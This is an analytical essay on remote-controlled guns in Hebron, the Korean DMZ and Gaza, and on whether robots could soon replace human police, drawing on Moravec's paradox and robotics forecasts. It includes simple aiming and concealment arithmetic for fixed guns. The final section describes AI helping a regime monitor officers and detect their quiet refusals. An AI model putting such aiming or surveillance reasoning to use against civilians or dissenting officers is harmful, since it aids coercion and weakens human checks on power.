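The gun in Hebron stood above a roadblock on Shuhada Street, where Israeli soldiers and Palestinian protesters had often clashed. Haaretz revealed the gun in September, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). A guard tower overlooking Al-Aroub, a crowded camp south of Bethlehem, held two more guns.

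The guns could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. After Haaretz published its story, the army said the Hebron gun would fire only sponge-tipped bullets during the pilot and ruled out live ammunition (AURDIP's reprint of the story, *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*). In Al-Aroub, residents said the guns had repeatedly drenched the camp in tear gas, and one shopkeeper had learned to keep every door and window shut (Los Angeles Times, *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, 2022).

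A soldier inside the tower chose the target and the ammunition. The software, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, could then lock the gun onto that person, or even onto one part of the body, and follow them through a crowd. When the soldier pressed the button, the gun fired only after the software had allowed for distance, wind and speed. This helps because a moving person is no longer in the same place when the bullet arrives. The gun has to aim ahead of them by

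lead = person's speed × distance ÷ bullet's speed.

Assuming a sponge-tipped bullet flies at 80 metres per second, it takes half a second to reach someone 40 metres away. If that person is running across the street at 5 metres per second, the gun has to aim 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres ahead of them. The software can calculate this far better than a nervous soldier can, but during that half second the person may stop or a child may step in front of them.

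Kamal Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old who lives in the camp, told Euronews (2022) that the gun "fires by itself", but he also said that a soldier presses a button first. Both descriptions fit because the software tracked and aimed while a person decided whom to shoot. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said there was always "a man in the loop" to judge whether a target was legitimate.

The army and the company argued that the guns protect soldiers and reduce harm to Palestinians, because accurate shots miss bystanders and can avoid sensitive parts of the body. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the think tank CNAS, agreed that a machine with better aim and no emotions could reduce violence, though he worried about the lack of international rules. Dror Sadot of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem pointed out that even sponge-tipped bullets can kill. Residents complained that the guns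 fired without warning. Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, feared that someone might hack the gun or that it would malfunction above a street hundreds of people use.

The argument about accuracy is reasonable for sponge-tipped bullets, but it doesn't apply to tear gas, which drifts into the homes of people who have done nothing. Better aim also may not reduce injuries if soldiers shoot more often because they are safe and firing is easy. Figures for shots and injuries before and after the guns arrived would help settle this, but the army does not seem to have published any.

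It is unclear whether either site still has its guns. In a long July 2026 interview about how Israel controls Hebron, Amro talked about checkpoints, cameras and bans on movement but did not mention the gun (Bairat, 2026, *Hebron is the laboratory of control*). The army may have removed it, or Amro may consider it less important than the checkpoints.

### A border with nobody to let through

South Korea's SGR-A1 is a sentry gun that Samsung began developing in 2006 for the demilitarised zone, the strip of land along the border with North Korea. According to Velez-Green's *The South Korean Sentry* (2015), it has three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a person 3.2 km away by day and 1.6 km away at night. It can call out a warning, recognise raised hands as surrender and fire a light machine gun at targets up to 800 metres away. According to Military Periscope's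 *SGR-1 sentry robot*, it also asks intruders for an access code.

Nobody outside the programme seems to know for certain whether the gun can fire without a person's permission. Samsung said in 2007 that someone has to turn a key before firing, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots cannot fire automatically. For the opposite view, Velez-Green cites a university report for the US Navy, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and many news articles. He also quotes the head of Samsung's development team, who said the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes "should" to imply that the robot is able to decide, but the sentence would be just as natural if it were not. Samsung's denials are weak evidence too, because earlier bad publicity over "killer robots" had given the company good reason to deny it.

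The technical difference is small, because a gun that can already detect a person, warn them and aim at them needs only a connection between the software and the trigger to fire on its own. Choosing a target is also unusually easy in the DMZ. Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat everyone there as an enemy, since very few civilians live in the zone and most North Korean refugees leave through China. Velez-Green, who defends such guns on this border, thinks they would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross illegally are no military threat.

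The open ground also gives a human operator time to decide. At night, someone who walks towards the gun at 1.5 metres per second needs about nine minutes to get from the edge of its detection range to the edge of its firing range:

(1,600 − 800) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 530 seconds.

A person who starts running from 15 metres away reaches a street checkpoint in about three seconds. Velez-Green bases the case for letting the gun fire by itself on other situations, such as snipers or simultaneous attacks at many points, when a few operators could not keep up.

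On flat ground, one gun could cover 800 metres on each side, so South Korea's 250 km border would need at least about 156 guns (250 ÷ 1.6), and more where there are hills. South Korea could surely afford that many, but in 2015 thousands of soldiers still guarded the border.

### Why a fixed gun is easier than a robot

As The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* (2007) pointed out, the designers of a stationary gun can ignore the problems with power, communications and traction that trouble mobile robots. Mains electricity removes the need to charge. If the duty cycle is close to 1 and 95% of the guns are in working order, which is an assumption, a round-the-clock post needs

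1 ÷ (1 × 0.95) ≈ 1.05 guns,

compared with 2.1 to 3.8 Unitree G1 humanoids. Someone still has to climb up to reload and clean the gun.

A cable can carry commands to a fixed gun, so it can avoid radio jamming. Recoil rocks an armed robot dog but not a concrete tower. The software works with the same scene every day, so engineers can measure the distance to every doorway in advance, and the camera's height makes it easier to track people in a crowd. The gun also doesn't need to climb stairs, turn handles or control its grip.

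This is why armies could install such guns long before humanoids could reliably climb stairs. It also means the guns' success is almost no evidence of how soon mobile robots will be able to police a town.

But the fixed position has a serious disadvantage, because an enemy can study the gun for years and will know exactly where it is on the day of an attack.

### The Gaza fence on 7 October 2023

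Israel had remote-controlled machine guns along its border with the Gaza Strip by 2016. Near Nahal Oz, soldiers watched the border on screens 24 hours a day and controlled a camera and a machine gun a couple of miles away, according to Michigan Public (2016). The guns therefore kept soldiers out of danger but still needed people to staff them at all hours.

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies attacked the guns and the systems they depended on. According to the Middle East Institute, drones dropped explosives on the generators of communication towers and on some of the gun turrets, snipers shot at cameras, and jamming blocked messages from the army's local headquarters. Such drones were available online for as little as $6,500, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). At that price, a hundred would have cost less than 0.1% of the $1 billion spent on the fence.

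At least one of the guns did fire. An officer at the Nahal Oz base used it against fighters heading for the base, but the screens began to go dark as the attackers shot the cameras, according to *Nahal Oz attack*. The gun may still have been intact, but an operator can't aim it without a camera view.

A remote gun stops working if any essential part fails. Suppose the gun, its camera, the communications tower and the control room each have an 80% chance of surviving the first minutes of an attack. If their failures are independent, all four survive only

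0.8⁴ = 41% of the time.

The real failures were worse because they were linked. According to American Affairs, the loss of the towers cut communication between several command centres and outposts at once. By contrast, losing one human guard does not stop guards at nearby posts from seeing.

The lookouts did well. One of them reported the first group of attackers at 6:31, before it broke through the fence, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, an account of the army's investigation. But a single sentry was guarding the base, about half of its soldiers were away for the weekend, and the army had locked away the watchtower machine guns. The attackers killed 53 soldiers there and burned the control room. A separate inquiry found that the control room was visible to the enemy and that only three of the region's five surveillance balloons were working, Israel National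 News reports.

It is hard to say how much difference working guns would have made. More than 1,500 attackers broke through in about 30 places along the 65 km barrier, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, and the army had also ignored warnings. The fence probably did the most damage by making commanders overconfident. They stationed few soldiers behind it because they trusted it so much. A government that replaced some guards with fixed guns would run the same risk, because it might not learn that the guns had failed until it needed the guards.

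### Machine guns on cranes

Israel has continued to use remote guns in Gaza. In June 2026 it put machine guns on 23 cranes there, according to *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (Carroll, 2026). Tamer Nahed, a journalist in Gaza, said the cranes were about 30 metres tall and their guns fired almost continuously at tents and streets. UNICEF said a gun on a crane had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights documented several attacks on civilian areas that killed or injured people. The article contains no Israeli response, and it is unclear how operators choose their targets.

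The height lets a gun shoot over buildings, but not at everything behind them. On flat ground, a building hides a strip of

hidden strip = distance to the building × building's height ÷ (gun's height − building's height).

A 10-metre-high building 100 metres from a gun mounted 30 metres up hides a strip of ground 50 metres long (100 × 10 ÷ 20). A 2-metre-high tent at the same distance hides only about 7 metres, and its fabric doesn't stop bullets, so the guns are most dangerous to people who have lost their houses.

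| Guns | What they fire | Who decides to fire | Who is usually in front of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebron and Al-Aroub, 2022 | Tear gas, stun grenades, sponge-tipped bullets | A soldier; at Al-Aroub, one in the tower | Residents, passers-by, protesters |
| SGR-A1, Korean border | Machine-gun bullets, up to 800 metres | Disputed | Almost nobody |
| Gaza fence, before October 2023 | Machine-gun bullets | Soldiers in a control room | Farmers, militants |
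| Gaza cranes, 2026 | Machine-gun bullets | Remote operators | People in tents and streets |

### Denying ground and controlling people

These guns can threaten or hurt people at a particular place, and the threat changes what people do. Mohanna and Bigot (2026) report in *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* that residents of Gaza avoid rooftops and spend less time in the open because of the guns mounted on cranes. An army can use this threat to make a field or street too dangerous to enter.

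Governing a population requires much more than remote-controlled guns can do. An occupying army wants most people to go to work, pass through checkpoints and obey many rules, and it wants to find the few who are hiding weapons. A gun on a tower can't search a bag, detain a suspect, enter a house or follow someone round a corner. In Al-Aroub, soldiers still stormed the camp on foot almost every night while the guns fired tear gas over it. *Further restrictions on Palestinian movement in the Israeli-controlled H2 area of Hebron*, published by the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), includes one woman's account of soldiers entering her home in large numbers and using her roof as an observation post.

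In June 2026, Israeli field commanders said that troops near the "yellow line" in Gaza, which marks the edge of the area under Israeli military control, had been ordered to arrest people who approached instead of shooting to kill. The army denied any change in its rules (Green Shaulov, 2026, *Officers say Gaza firing rules softened near ceasefire line*). If the order was real, a remote-controlled gun on a crane could not have carried it out, because someone has to walk over and make the arrest.

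In late July, residents and Hamas officials said Israel had moved the line forward and driven more people from their homes (South China Morning Post, *Gazans uprooted as Israel expands ‘yellow line’ military zone*, 2026). In August, soldiers at the line still saw Hamas members moving among the ruins (Green Shaulov, *Hamas is still working. They are entrenching themselves*, 2026). Even with cranes, troops and a shifting boundary, Israel had not stopped Hamas from operating on the other side. An army could go further and make a whole district so deadly that everyone left, but it would then have nobody there to govern.

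Most of the fixed machines that control what people do are not guns. Hebron's checkpoints have turnstiles and metal detectors. According to Amnesty International, a system called Red Wolf scans Palestinians' faces there and helps automate restrictions on their movement. Amro, citing UN statistics, says the restricted part of the city has about 34 checkpoints per square kilometre, and that some let through only residents of the closed area behind them. Across the West Bank, OCHA counted 849 obstacles to movement in February 2025, including 288 road gates, of which 172 were frequently closed.

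An army could combine a turnstile, face recognition and a remote gun so that registered residents pass automatically, with no soldier beside the turnstile, and anyone who climbs over risks being shot. This would probably work for most crossings, since most people would cooperate under that threat. But if 3,000 people cross each day and the system fails to recognise 1% of them, 30 residents a day would be stuck. Others would arrive with a heavy bag, a sick child or a visitor who isn't on the list. A soldier on a video link could open the turnstile for some of them, but searching the bag or arresting the visitor would still require someone on the spot.

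## Moravec's paradox and forecasts for machines that could replace human enforcers

Almost any adult can learn to search a bag or lead someone away by the arm, but robots can't yet do either reliably. Researchers call this pattern *Moravec's paradox*, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. They often cite it as a reason to expect capable robots only in the distant future, although Moravec himself expected computers to be powerful enough for such robots by about now.

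### What Moravec observed

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that engineers could fairly easily make a computer match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but would struggle, and might even fail, to make one perceive and move as well as a one-year-old child. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he wrote that his own university, Carnegie Mellon, had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but that roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces.

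Moravec explained the difference by evolution. Animals have had to see and move to survive for hundreds of millions of years, so their brains became extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it seems hard only because people are bad at it.

Moravec thought faster computers would close the gap, and he estimated how fast they had to be. Copying the retina's detection of edges and movement takes about a billion operations per second. Scaling this up by the number of neurons in the whole brain, about 10,000 times as many, gives

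10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³ operations per second.

Moravec used the falling price of computing to predict that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by about 2020 or 2030, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

The computing power arrived roughly on time. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has about as much raw processing power as a human brain. But in 1991, Moravec also expected the first general-purpose robots, able to climb stairs safely and handle most objects, between 2000 and 2010. No robot does both reliably today, so his forecast was at least 16 years too early.

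In an exchange published as Moravec and Hanson (1998), Moravec said that unconscious skills require terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as computing power. Robots still lack much of this knowledge.

### A description, an explanation and a prediction

People use the paradox to make three separate claims. The first is that computers could reason before they could see and move. The second is that evolution explains this order. The third is a prediction that physical work will remain hard to automate long after AI has taken over desk work. Someone can accept the first claim and still expect robots to catch up soon.

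The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox is even an accurate description. In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Suppose there were 100 tasks, 25 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. A task's difficulty for people would then be unrelated to its difficulty for machines. But if researchers discussed only the 50 tasks on which people and machines differ, every task in that group that was hard for people would be easy for machines, and the paradox would seem to hold without exception.

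This is a good objection to the paradox as a general rule, but it matters less for police work. Restraining a struggling person is much harder for robots than for trained officers, whatever the pattern across all tasks. Moravec's remark about chess pieces also still applies 35 years later. Tic-tac-toe, which Narayanan lists as easy for both people and machines, becomes hard when a robot has to play it physically. In a simulator where robot arms have to play the game, today's best robot software scores 50%, according to *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026).

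Moravec's explanation also needs some correction. He wrote that the brain contains a billion years of experience, but Erdil points out that the genome, at about 400 megabytes, is far too small to pass that experience on. Storing the strength of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution can therefore have supplied only the brain's structure, its way of learning and some instincts. If Erdil is right, engineers need to find a better way for robots to learn rather than recreate a billion years of experience, and a single discovery could bring them much closer.

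### Theorems and doors in 2026

The events of 2026 fit the prediction well. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a computer science conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Meanwhile, a leading engineer of humanoid robots said that his company's robot could not reliably handle any doorway.

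Erdil had predicted this order in December 2024, when he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and AI research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. This was a fairly safe prediction, because language models were already getting much better at mathematics, but it has held up better than Narayanan's view that the paradox has no predictive power.

The reason may be feedback rather than evolution. Narayanan suggests that AI learns a skill quickly when the feedback is immediate and accurate. A chess game has a clear result, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line.

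This explanation fits the history of robotics better than the evolutionary one does. Walking is far older than mathematics, and Moravec named mobility as one of the hard skills. But robots went from falling over in 2015 to climbing test stairs without a mistake in 2026, largely because simulators gave neural networks immediate feedback on whether they had fallen. Moravec also named perception, and computer vision improved dramatically in about 2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips. Handling objects is still hard, and it is the skill on which simulators give the least accurate feedback.

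The two explanations lead to different forecasts for police work. If feedback is what matters, robots could soon become good at opening locks, because they can practise on thousands of real ones and a lock either opens or doesn't. Restraining people would stay difficult for longer, because robots can't safely practise it thousands of times.

### A shortage of 100,000 years

The best-known argument for a long delay is about data. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, starts from the text and images that companies use to train large AI models. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view them all. The largest set of robot recordings reported by August 2025 contained about one year of data, which many people and robots had collected in just under a year. At that rate, matching the language models would take

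100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, doesn't expect to wait that long. The calculation shows how slowly teleoperation produces training data.

The answer depends almost entirely on the number of robots. If all 38,000 humanoids that makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026 recorded useful work for eight hours a day, they would collect

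38,000 × 8 ÷ 24 ≈ 12,700 years of data per year

and reach 100,000 in about eight years. In practice, most of these robots dance or stand in laboratories. Variety also matters, because a robot that sorts the same brackets all day soon stops learning anything new.

Other sources of data have their own problems. YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from a flat picture. Simulators can produce unlimited data, but an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

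It is also unclear whether robots need 100,000 years of data. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says they will need even more data than language models because physical work is more complex. According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as the biggest language models. The amount of data seems to support Goldberg, but he measures data in years, and the child took it in over only four. A robot that learned as efficiently as a child could need only a tiny fraction of 100,000 years of data, although nobody knows how to build one.

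Goldberg proposes combining AI with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell for one narrow job. The data they collect while working then helps them learn similar jobs. Machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, have sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years' worth of data in four years. In 2025 they still dropped a package a few times an hour.

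Police robots could improve in the same way at the jobs they already do, such as warning cyclists, but that would not teach them to make arrests.

### The missing sense of touch

Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, believes that humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he pointed out that AI learned speech, vision and language from material that people already knew how to record well. Telephone engineers, for example, had already worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.

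A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took four times as long.

She did eventually light the match, so the demonstration is weaker evidence against slow robots than against fast ones. A guard robot that takes half a minute to unlock a door is still useful. Brooks's argument is stronger for tasks where the hand is out of sight. One of his readers objected that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that without touch, nobody can reach into a pocket they can't see into and pull out the right object. Police have to do this when they search people.

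Brooks also thinks companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. Most learning methods connect what a robot senses at each moment directly to its next movement. People often seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot may have to learn the plan as well.

### Eleven years of self-driving cars

A robot that works in a demonstration may still be many years from regular service. According to Understanding AI, the roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote that robot learning for manual work "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars".

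In 2015, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence. A year later, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. By late summer 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was running driverless taxis in 11 cities, but nobody could buy a fully self-driving car. If robot hands in 2026 are where self-driving cars were in 2015, and progress at the same rate, they would reach similarly limited service in about 2037.

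Even Waymo's cars still depend on people. In July 2026, Brooks listed three groups of them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*: people who answer passengers' calls, people who send the cars instructions (for example, to ignore a traffic light that has lost power), and gig workers who close doors that passengers have left open. Robot police would probably need similar helpers, who could refuse to work, but a government would need fewer of them than it now needs officers.

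A dictatorship might deploy robots faster than Waymo has deployed driverless cars. Waymo has had to deal with legal opposition and prove that its cars crash less often than human drivers. A regime that ignores courts and accepts injuries could put unfinished robots on the street. Those robots would still face an enormous number of unusual situations, which Understanding AI considers probably the biggest problem for driverless cars, and people resisting the police would create new ones on purpose.

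### Ten times faster since June

The strongest evidence for a shorter wait comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared 44 robot control systems from 2022 to 2026 using almost 400,000 simulated trials. They put every system and every task on one scale, similar to the Elo ratings of chess players:

odds of success = 10^((robot's rating − task's rating) ÷ 400)

A robot succeeds half the time at a task with the same rating as its own. Most tests give partial credit. The best system in October 2026 rated 500 points above the best one of 2022, so its odds of success on any given task are 10^(500 ÷ 400) ≈ 18 times as high. The best systems gained about 70 points a year until June 2026 and have since gained about 730 a year.

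If this pace continues, the best system will score at least 50% on nine-tenths of the tasks in RoboDojo, the hardest of the four tests, by about September 2027. A few months of fast progress are a weak basis for a forecast, though, and 50% is far too low for most guard work. To get from 50% to 99.9% on a task, a robot needs another

400 × log₁₀(999) ≈ 1,200 points.

That would take about 20 months at the pace since June, seven years at the average pace of all 44 systems (171 points a year), and 17 years at the best systems' earlier pace. So the forecast depends greatly on whether the recent faster pace continues.

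Real streets are also harder than tidy simulations. In one benchmark, randomly varying the scene made a typical task about 11 times as hard, enough to lower a score from 50% to 8%. All four tests are simulations, so Goldberg's objection to simulated contact applies to them.

General-purpose language models with no robot training produced the most surprising results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, ranked 39th of the 44 systems, and GPT-6-Astra, released five months later, ranked sixth. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for the best specialised system. The language models that Yang and colleagues analysed did better than expected on open-ended tasks and worse on precise or long ones. These results undermine a simple version of the paradox, in which progress in reasoning does not improve physical skill.

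Robots also need fewer examples to learn a task than they used to. If the new models that learn from a single demonstration work outside controlled settings, Goldberg's calculation overstates how much new data each police task would require.

Forecasters have been misled before by the limits of the technology of their time. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* gives the example of Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed in 2013 that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Generative AI has since shown that this assumption was wrong.

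### What AI researchers can and cannot speed up

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Similar systems could help with robotics research by writing better simulators, designing touch sensors and testing thousands of learning methods. It is unclear whether they contributed to the jump in robot scores since June.

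Research is only part of the wait, however:

total time = research time ÷ speed-up + time for building and testing

Suppose useful robot hands would take ten years to develop without AI's help, with six years for research and four for building the robots and testing them around people. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total would fall to 6 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.6 years, and faster research alone could not bring it below four years.

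Large fleets can shorten some of the testing. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures someone less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of operation without an injury. A thousand robots can do that in 30 hours. But if a joint wears out after 5,000 hours, the developer won't find out until one robot has run that long, which takes about seven months without a break, however large the fleet. Engineers can speed this up by running parts hotter or under heavier loads, but they may then miss faults that appear only in normal use, such as the slowly bending circuit board in Agility's robots.

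Understanding AI makes a similar point about the danger of falling robots, which faster AI progress won't necessarily solve. Brooks's experience suggests even longer delays. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations, and that he has rarely seen a technology used in a deployed robot less than ten years after its first demonstration. If robot hands need a new idea, those delays add up to at least 20 years before robots with such hands enter service. But Brooks learned these time scales when people did all the research, so they may be too long if AI speeds it up.

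### Who expects what, and by when

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is among the optimists. Scientific American reports that he called the remaining gap "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Six months later, Brooks wrote that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Sankaet Pathak of Foundation, which makes the Phantom humanoid, has given one of the few forecasts about robots doing something close to an arrest.

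| Forecaster | What they expect | Their interest | Their record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991 | Robots that climb stairs and handle most objects, 2000 to 2010 | Ran a robotics laboratory | At least 16 years too early |
| Jensen Huang, March 2025 | Robots overcome their physical limits within a few years | Sells chips and software to robot makers | Too vague to score |
| Goldberg, September 2025 | No humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years | Co-founded two robotics companies | Robots have since peeled oranges, one of his examples of a very subtle task |
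| Brooks, September 2025 | No profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity for more than ten years | Sells wheeled warehouse robots | Mostly right or too optimistic since 2018, by his own scoring |
| Sankaet Pathak, spring 2026 | Robots that can seize a particular person in 5 to 10 years | Sells humanoids to armed forces | Planned 10,000 robots for 2026 and had built about ten by September |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2026 | Software that scores at least 50% on most of the hardest simulated tasks by about September 2027 | University researchers | Too early to score |

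Brooks has the longest record of dated forecasts, but many of them give only the earliest year in which something might happen. Such forecasts look accurate as long as progress is slow. In July 2026, Brooks stood by a more useful forecast from 2018, that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040.

Goldberg's record on particular tasks is worse. In A3's *Marketing's Paradox*, he called tying a shoe, peeling an orange and buttoning a shirt very subtle tasks, and said that nobody would see a robot button a shirt "for a long time". He may be right about the shirt, but robots have since peeled oranges, even without a tool, so his sense of which tasks are hard doesn't reliably predict when robots will do them.

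At the other extreme, Rintamaki predicted in *The One Nine Thesis* that by the end of 2026 robots would be able to do manual tasks in general at human speed and with 90% reliability. With less than a month left, this prediction looks almost certain to fail. Robots reach 90% reliability on specific jobs they have trained for, but are usually much slower than people.

The forecasts are closer together than they seem because they concern different tasks. Pathak's range for seizing a person runs from 2031 to 2036, while Brooks and Goldberg rule out their own milestones until at least late 2035. Both sides could therefore be right about the mid-2030s. For robots to make arrests before 2030, the recent jump in scores in simulation would have to continue and carry over to handling people who struggle.

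### AI that plans before it can grab

Until then, a government may have AI that can plan a police operation but no robots that can carry it out. Such an AI could assign patrols, watch thousands of cameras and direct human officers. The officers could still refuse, but the AI could compare their orders with their locations and body-camera video, and might detect quiet refusals like that of the Serbian police who ignored an order over the radio. It could also help a ruler choose the most obedient officers for each job. These uses would weaken the protection that refusal provides, even before robots replace any officers.

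The paradox is also no barrier to robots in jobs that need little dexterity, such as patrolling a corridor. Better perception and reasoning will improve machines at these jobs even if their hands stay clumsy for another twenty years.

People and robots may not keep sharing the work indefinitely, and a contributor to the online discussion *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* warns that the paradox makes people complacent about this. In chess, teams of people and computers were stronger than computers alone for only a short time. Police work consists of many different tasks, so replacement would probably be slower and more uneven, but officers could lose a particular task quickly once robots do it well.

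Progress in robots that care for the elderly could give early warning of robots that can make arrests. A robot that helps someone out of bed has to hold a human body firmly without hurting it, but the person cooperates. Brooks predicted in 2018 that robots would not provide this kind of physical help with several tasks before 2028. In July 2026, he wrote that there was still no solid demonstration of a robot doing even one of them, whether getting someone out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. A robot that can't safely lift a willing patient probably can't restrain a prisoner who fights back, unless the people using it don't care about injuries.
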